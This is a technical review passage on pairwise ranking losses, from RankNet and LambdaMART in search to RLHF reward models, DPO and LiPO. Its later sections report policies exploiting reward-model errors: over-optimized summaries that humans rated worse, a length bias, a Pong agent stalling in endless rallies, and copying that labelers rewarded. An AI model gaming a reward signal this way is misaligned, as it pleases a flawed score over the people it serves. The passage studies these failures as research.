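Here w_i is the rate at which λ_i shrinks as s_i rises. Each pair that includes document i contributes |ΔNDCG| P(1 − P) to w_i, where P is the pair's predicted probability. Dividing by the sum of the w_i gives a Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how far the scores should move.

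In the four-page example, suppose the first tree puts the two relevant pages in one leaf and the two irrelevant pages in the other. The relevant pages have lambdas of 0.187 and 0.364, and their w_i add up to 0.0844, so their leaf gets the value 0.551 / 0.0844 = 6.52. The other leaf gets −6.52. With η = 0.1, the scores change from 3, 2, 1 and 0 to 2.35, 2.65, 0.35 and 0.65. Each relevant page overtakes the irrelevant page directly above it, and NDCG rises from 0.65 to 0.92.

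A real leaf holds documents from many queries. LambdaRank updates all of a network's weights after each query, whereas LambdaMART chooses each split using all the training data that reaches it. Burges points out that LambdaMART can therefore accept a split that worsens the ranking for some queries if the total improves. LambdaMART can also start training from an existing ranker's scores instead of zero, which makes it easy to adapt a ranker to new data.

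### The Yahoo challenge

In 2010 Yahoo held a public competition on its search data. Of the 1,055 teams that registered, 383 submitted at least one entry. The organizers ranked entries by expected reciprocal rank (ERR), which is based on a model of a user who reads down the list and stops at the first satisfying result. ERR is the average of 1 divided by the position of that result.

A Microsoft team led by Burges won the main track. *Learning to Rank Using an Ensemble of Lambda-Gradient Models* (Burges, Svore and colleagues, 2011) describes the team's entry, which combined 12 models: eight LambdaMART models, two LambdaRank networks, and two boosted trees that estimated each document's probability of being relevant. The team trained half of the lambda models for ERR and half for NDCG. It tried several elaborate ways of combining the models and found that adding their normalized scores worked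 as well as any.

The scores are weaker evidence for the lambdas than the win alone would be. The winning ERR was 0.4686, and the runner-up scored 0.4679 without using lambdas, a difference that was not significant. Chapelle and Chang also ran two simple baselines. A linear ranking SVM scored 0.4368, and boosted trees that predicted each document's grade by plain regression scored 0.4620. Replacing a linear scorer with trees therefore gained 0.025, and the winning ensemble added only 0.007 more. Chapelle and Chang concluded that the choice of loss matters less once the scorer is flexible enough. The Microsoft team's own tests support this conclusion. LambdaMART trained for NDCG reached 0.779 on that measure, compared with 0.772 for the boosted trees without lambdas and 0.757 for the LambdaRank network.

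In 2015 the RankNet paper won the International Conference on Machine Learning's Test of Time award, which goes to the paper from ten years earlier with the greatest academic impact. Burges wrote in Microsoft's retrospective on the award that Bing was then using boosted tree ensembles, the project's third generation of rankers.

### Use in 2026

LambdaMART is still the usual choice for ranking items described by a table of numerical features. *EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) calls it the standard method for such data and notes that XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used libraries for boosted trees, both include it. *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (Gaydhani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a LambdaMART ranker that the retailer Target uses in product search to merge results from several search systems. It was trained on about 60 million examples labeled from clicks, additions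 to the cart and purchases. In a randomized test on Target.com, it raised the purchase rate by 2.85% compared with a fixed rule for interleaving the results, and 95% of ranking requests took less than 50 milliseconds. The gain shows the value of a learned ranker but doesn't isolate the contribution of the lambdas.

*LURE-RAG* (2026) uses LambdaMART as a lightweight way to choose which documents a language model should read before answering, with labels that measure how useful each document is to the model. *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026), an entry in a search competition, used XGBoost to reorder results from keyword search and a neural retriever. The paper calls its ranker LambdaMART, but the ranker was trained with a pairwise loss and NDCG was used only for evaluation, so it may be closer to RankNet with trees. *LambdaRankIC* (2026) replaces NDCG with a rank correlation used in financial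 prediction.

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of loss. *Metric-agnostic Learning-to-Rank via Boosting and Rank Approximation* (2026) criticizes many papers for claiming to beat LambdaMART after testing only a weaker version from an older library, RankLib. Wang and colleagues reported that LambdaMART scored 0.441 on the Microsoft dataset in RankLib with mostly default settings, and 0.507 in LightGBM after tuning. That gap is more than ten times the gain from their best new loss in LightGBM. Much of the gap came from LightGBM's larger trees.

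Patel and Patel had a language model search for a better gradient for LambdaMART, using hotel bookings from Expedia. The new versions seemed to improve steadily on the small dataset used to select them. On about 60,000 unseen queries, the best one beat its starting point by 0.0002 in NDCG, a difference well within what chance could produce, and ordinary LambdaMART with tuned settings beat all the new versions. When the language model could also change the features and combine several models, it found rankers that beat tuned LambdaMART on unseen queries.

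## The same loss in reward models, from 2017

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called a policy, to choose actions that earn a high total reward. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward, but people can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained a neural network, called a reward model, on people's choices between two attempts and used its output as the reward. This procedure is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

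### Comparing video clips

The experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of the policy's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and then chose the better one, called them equally good, or declined to compare them. The reward model r gives a number to each moment t of a clip, based on the policy's observation o_t and action a_t. The clip's score is the sum:

s = sum over moments t of r(o_t, a_t)

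The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P = e^(s_1) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2))

Training minimizes the cross-entropy between P and the person's answer, which is coded as 1 or 0 for a clear choice and 1/2 for a tie. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that the person could not compare.

P has the Bradley–Terry form, so this is RankNet's loss, with the same treatment of ties. The parts correspond as follows:

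| RankNet | Video clips | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Task | Prompt |
| Document | Clip | Response |
| Network's output for a document | Sum of the network's outputs over a clip | Network's output for a prompt and response |
| Score used to sort documents | Score used as a reward | Score used as a reward |

Unlike in RankNet, a clip's score is the sum of the rewards at each moment, so every moment in the clip gets the same push, P̄ − P. A single comparison doesn't show which moment made the clip better, so the network has to learn that from many.

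Christiano and colleagues also adjusted the loss to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better. This changes the predicted probability from P to 0.05 + 0.9P. When the network scores the preferred clip 5 points below the other, the plain loss is 5.007 and the push is 0.993. With the adjustment, the loss is 2.88 and the push is 0.107. A wrong answer therefore affects the network much less, but the network is also slower to correct a pair that it has badly misordered.

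With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward formula. On the robotics tasks, training on comparisons worked much better than training the network to predict the clips' true total rewards, but on Atari games neither approach was consistently better.

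### From clips to text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a language model, GPT-2. Labelers read four possible outputs for a prompt and picked the best. If the outputs have rewards r_0 to r_3 and the labeler picks output b, the loss is

−log( e^(r_b) / (e^(r_0) + e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3)) )

With two outputs instead of four, this loss is the pairwise logistic loss. The researchers asked labelers about four outputs at a time because reading the prompt takes much of a labeler's effort.

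Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to comparing pairs in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained the reward model on them with the pairwise logistic loss. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this reward model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitating human summaries.

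InstructGPT extended the method to general instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. With nine responses, each response belongs to eight pairs, so the network trained on the same text eight times. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as a single batch element. The network then scores each response once, and all the pairs contribute to the same update.

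Microsoft had used the same regrouping to speed up RankNet. Ouyang and colleagues also saved computation this way, and their reward model became much more accurate on comparisons held out from training. They divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, so a prompt with 36 pairs counts as much as one with 6. RankNet sums the loss over all pairs, which gives more weight to queries with more pairs.

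RankNet allows measured targets, but InstructGPT made little use of them. To save money, the researchers had a single contractor label most comparisons, so the target was 1 for whichever response that contractor preferred. Yet contractors agreed only about 73% of the time.

### Did the loss come from RankNet?

None of these four papers cites the RankNet paper. Christiano and colleagues credit the Bradley–Terry model, the Elo rating system for chess, and a choice rule by the psychologists Luce and Shepard that generalizes Bradley–Terry. The Bradley–Terry model and cross-entropy are enough to derive the loss, so Christiano and colleagues did not need RankNet.

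Christiano and colleagues' method does, however, have an indirect link to search. They wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and coauthors. In the earlier paper, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), a learning agent demonstrates a behavior and an expert judges whether it beats the best one so far. The agent's scorer was a ranking SVM. *APRIL* cites Thorsten Joachims for this technique, which he had used in 2002 to learn from clicks on search results.

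Akrour and colleagues described each behavior by the fraction of time the agent spent in each of a set of states, and the scorer multiplied each fraction by a learned weight. A behavior's score was therefore an average of rewards over time, similar to the 2017 paper, where a clip's score is a sum of rewards. This line of work took a pairwise ranking method from search, but that method used the hinge loss. Christiano and colleagues instead used a neural network and the logistic loss, which they credited to Bradley and Terry.

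The clearest acknowledgment came in 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their reward modeling approach "was developed in prior work on learning to rank". They cited Liu's textbook, which covers RankNet, and Joachims's work on clicks. Two of the coauthors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had also worked on the 2017 paper that introduced the loss to deep reinforcement learning and on the 2019 paper. But the statement credits the field rather than RankNet in particular, and it doesn't show what Christiano and Amodei had read by 2017. The missing citations don't prove that they were unaware of RankNet. The published record supports the view that the loss came from Bradley and Terry, with some influence from search ranking, but it doesn't show that the loss came directly from RankNet.

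### DPO: the language model as its own scorer

When RLHF trains a language model, it usually penalizes the policy for drifting away from the original model. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

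π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. But the pairwise logistic loss depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards, and Z(x) cancels in that difference because it is the same for both responses to a prompt.

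Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues used this fact in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO. They define the score of a response as

s(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

and train the language model itself to minimize log(1 + e^(−(s_w − s_l))), where s_w is the score of the preferred response and s_l that of the other. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other. The lead is then 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139, which gives a predicted preference of 0.535.

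DPO does not need a separate reward model or to generate new responses during training. In the DPO paper's experiments, it matched or improved on the quality of RLHF's responses in summarization and single-turn dialogue.

### LiPO and full rankings

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) made the connection to RankNet explicit. It treats the prompt as a query and the responses as documents, and credits the pairwise logistic loss to Burges and colleagues. It proves that, with two responses per prompt, applying this loss to DPO's scores gives exactly DPO. The ranking SVM's hinge loss likewise gives a version of another method, SLiC. One coauthor, Xuanhui Wang, had earlier led the *LambdaLoss* work on search ranking. The proof shows that the losses are the same, but a connection made by search-ranking researchers in 2024 is not evidence about where DPO's loss came from.

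The connection suggested trying other losses from search on DPO's scores. One is based on the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to full rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best item from the whole list, then the best of the rest, and so on. If the items in ranked order have scores s_1 to s_K, the probability of the ranking is

product over k = 1, …, K of e^(s_k) / (e^(s_k) + … + e^(s_K))

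With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top item is chosen first with probability 0.665 and the second item is chosen next with probability 0.731, so the full ranking has probability 0.486. Ziegler and colleagues' loss for picking the best of four uses only the first choice.

Another option, LiPO-λ, multiplies each pair's logistic loss by a LambdaRank-style weight, so that pairs matter more when their labels differ widely or when one response is near the top. Liu and colleagues tested these losses on T5, a Google language model, with 770 million parameters and eight responses per prompt. A larger reward model compared the responses in pairs, and each response's label was its average probability of winning. These are the results on Reddit summaries:

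| Loss | Win rate judged by the reward model | Win rate judged by PaLM 2 | Chosen as best by human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | 88.5% | 67.1% | 19% |
| Plackett–Luce | 88.3% | 67.1% | 16% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 68.3% | 40% |

The win rates are against the dataset's reference summaries. The first column is the weakest evidence, because the reward model that judged the summaries also supplied the training labels. The gain was smaller when PaLM 2, a separate language model, judged the summaries, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Human raters favored LiPO-λ more clearly, but their average ratings on a 1-to-5 scale were close, at 3.80 for LiPO-λ and 3.63 for DPO. On a dialogue dataset, raters chose LiPO-λ 27% of the time and each of the other two methods 20% of the time.

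All three methods used the full list of eight responses, so LiPO-λ's advantage did not come from seeing more data. It was also the only method that improved steadily as the lists grew longer. The Plackett–Luce loss, which treats a ranking as a whole, did no better than ordinary pairs. In a further test using human rankings of three responses, LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons with the reference and DPO won 25.5%. That test had only 155 prompts, so the difference is two or three prompts.

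### Maximizing a score instead of sorting by it

A search engine only sorts by its scores, so doubling all of them doesn't change the order. In RLHF, the scale of the rewards matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Suppose the original model gives two responses with equal probability and β is 1. If their rewards differ by 1, the best policy picks the better response 73% of the time. Doubling the rewards raises this to 88%. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's outputs.

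The scores also have an arbitrary offset for each prompt, just as RankNet's do for each query, so a reward model could score every answer to one prompt above every answer to another even if the answers are no better. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their rewards so that human-written summaries scored 0 on average, and InstructGPT's developers did much the same, but a single shift cannot remove the differences between prompts' offsets. The offsets do not affect the best policy, because Z(x) absorbs them. They can still make training noisier, since the size of a reward depends partly on the prompt, and they make a fixed quality threshold across prompts unreliable.

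Adding the same constant to the reward at every moment of the video clips doesn't change the loss. If some episodes could end early, a positive constant would reward the policy just for prolonging the episode. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings, which avoided this problem, but they did so because an early ending would reveal information about the task.

Errors also matter more in a reward model than in a ranker. When a ranker overrates a document, one list of results gets worse. Training a policy on a reward model pushes it toward the outputs that score highest, which are often the ones the model overrates most. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training policies against one reward model with penalties of different strengths. With light optimization, people liked the summaries better than before. With more optimization, people's preferences fell well below the reward model's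 predictions, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human judgments. One known flaw was a bias toward length. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the new version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Fresh comparisons can help because they cover the policy's new behavior. In the Atari experiments, a reward model trained only on early comparisons sometimes led to a Pong policy that neither lost nor scored points and instead repeated the same rally endlessly.

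Other errors come from the labelers. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model that copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Changing the loss would not fix this, because the reward model had correctly learned what the labelers preferred.

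### Current losses and their rivals

The plain pairwise logistic loss, which this literature calls the Bradley–Terry loss, is still in common use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, used it to train a reward model that judges the quality of a language model's reasoning. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, compared pairs of solutions that both reached the correct answer, and the researchers dropped ties instead of giving them a target of 1/2. Using the reward model to choose among candidate solutions raised performance by up to 19.3%, and adding its score to the reward in reinforcement learning raised it by up to 3.9%.

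A common complaint about the plain loss is that it shows which response is better but not whether either is good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a reward model that gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The probability that one response beats another is the probability that its rating is higher. Suppose response A has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for ratings 1, 2 and 3, and response B has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A beats B with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63, B beats A with probability 0.11, and they tie with probability 0.26. A wide spread of ratings can signal uncertainty or disagreement among labelers, which a single score cannot do. If quality instead varies continuously and follows a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape, the approach reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

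The ordinal model based on Qwen2.5-32B averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model from DeepSeek, but the Bradley–Terry model did better on two of the four. The two reward models were also built on different language models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

Defenders of the plain loss argue that better data helps more than a new formula. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, cut 378,000 preference pairs to about 80,000. They also tested several other losses, focusing on the margin between preferred and rejected responses, and reported that the plain loss consistently did best. One of their models ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench in October 2024, but *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports known data contamination in RewardBench, which weakens that evidence.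 In that paper's comparison, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 93.8 on RewardBench but only between 56 and 61 on the other three benchmarks.

A third approach keeps the plain loss and adds a second training objective. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network to rank preference pairs and to predict separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. They then optimized a policy on kinds of prompts that the reward model had not seen in training. Two existing methods for preventing policies from exploiting reward errors each failed in at least one test, while the policy trained with the combined model kept improving. However, they measured improvement with another reward model, so these tests do not show whether people would have agreed.
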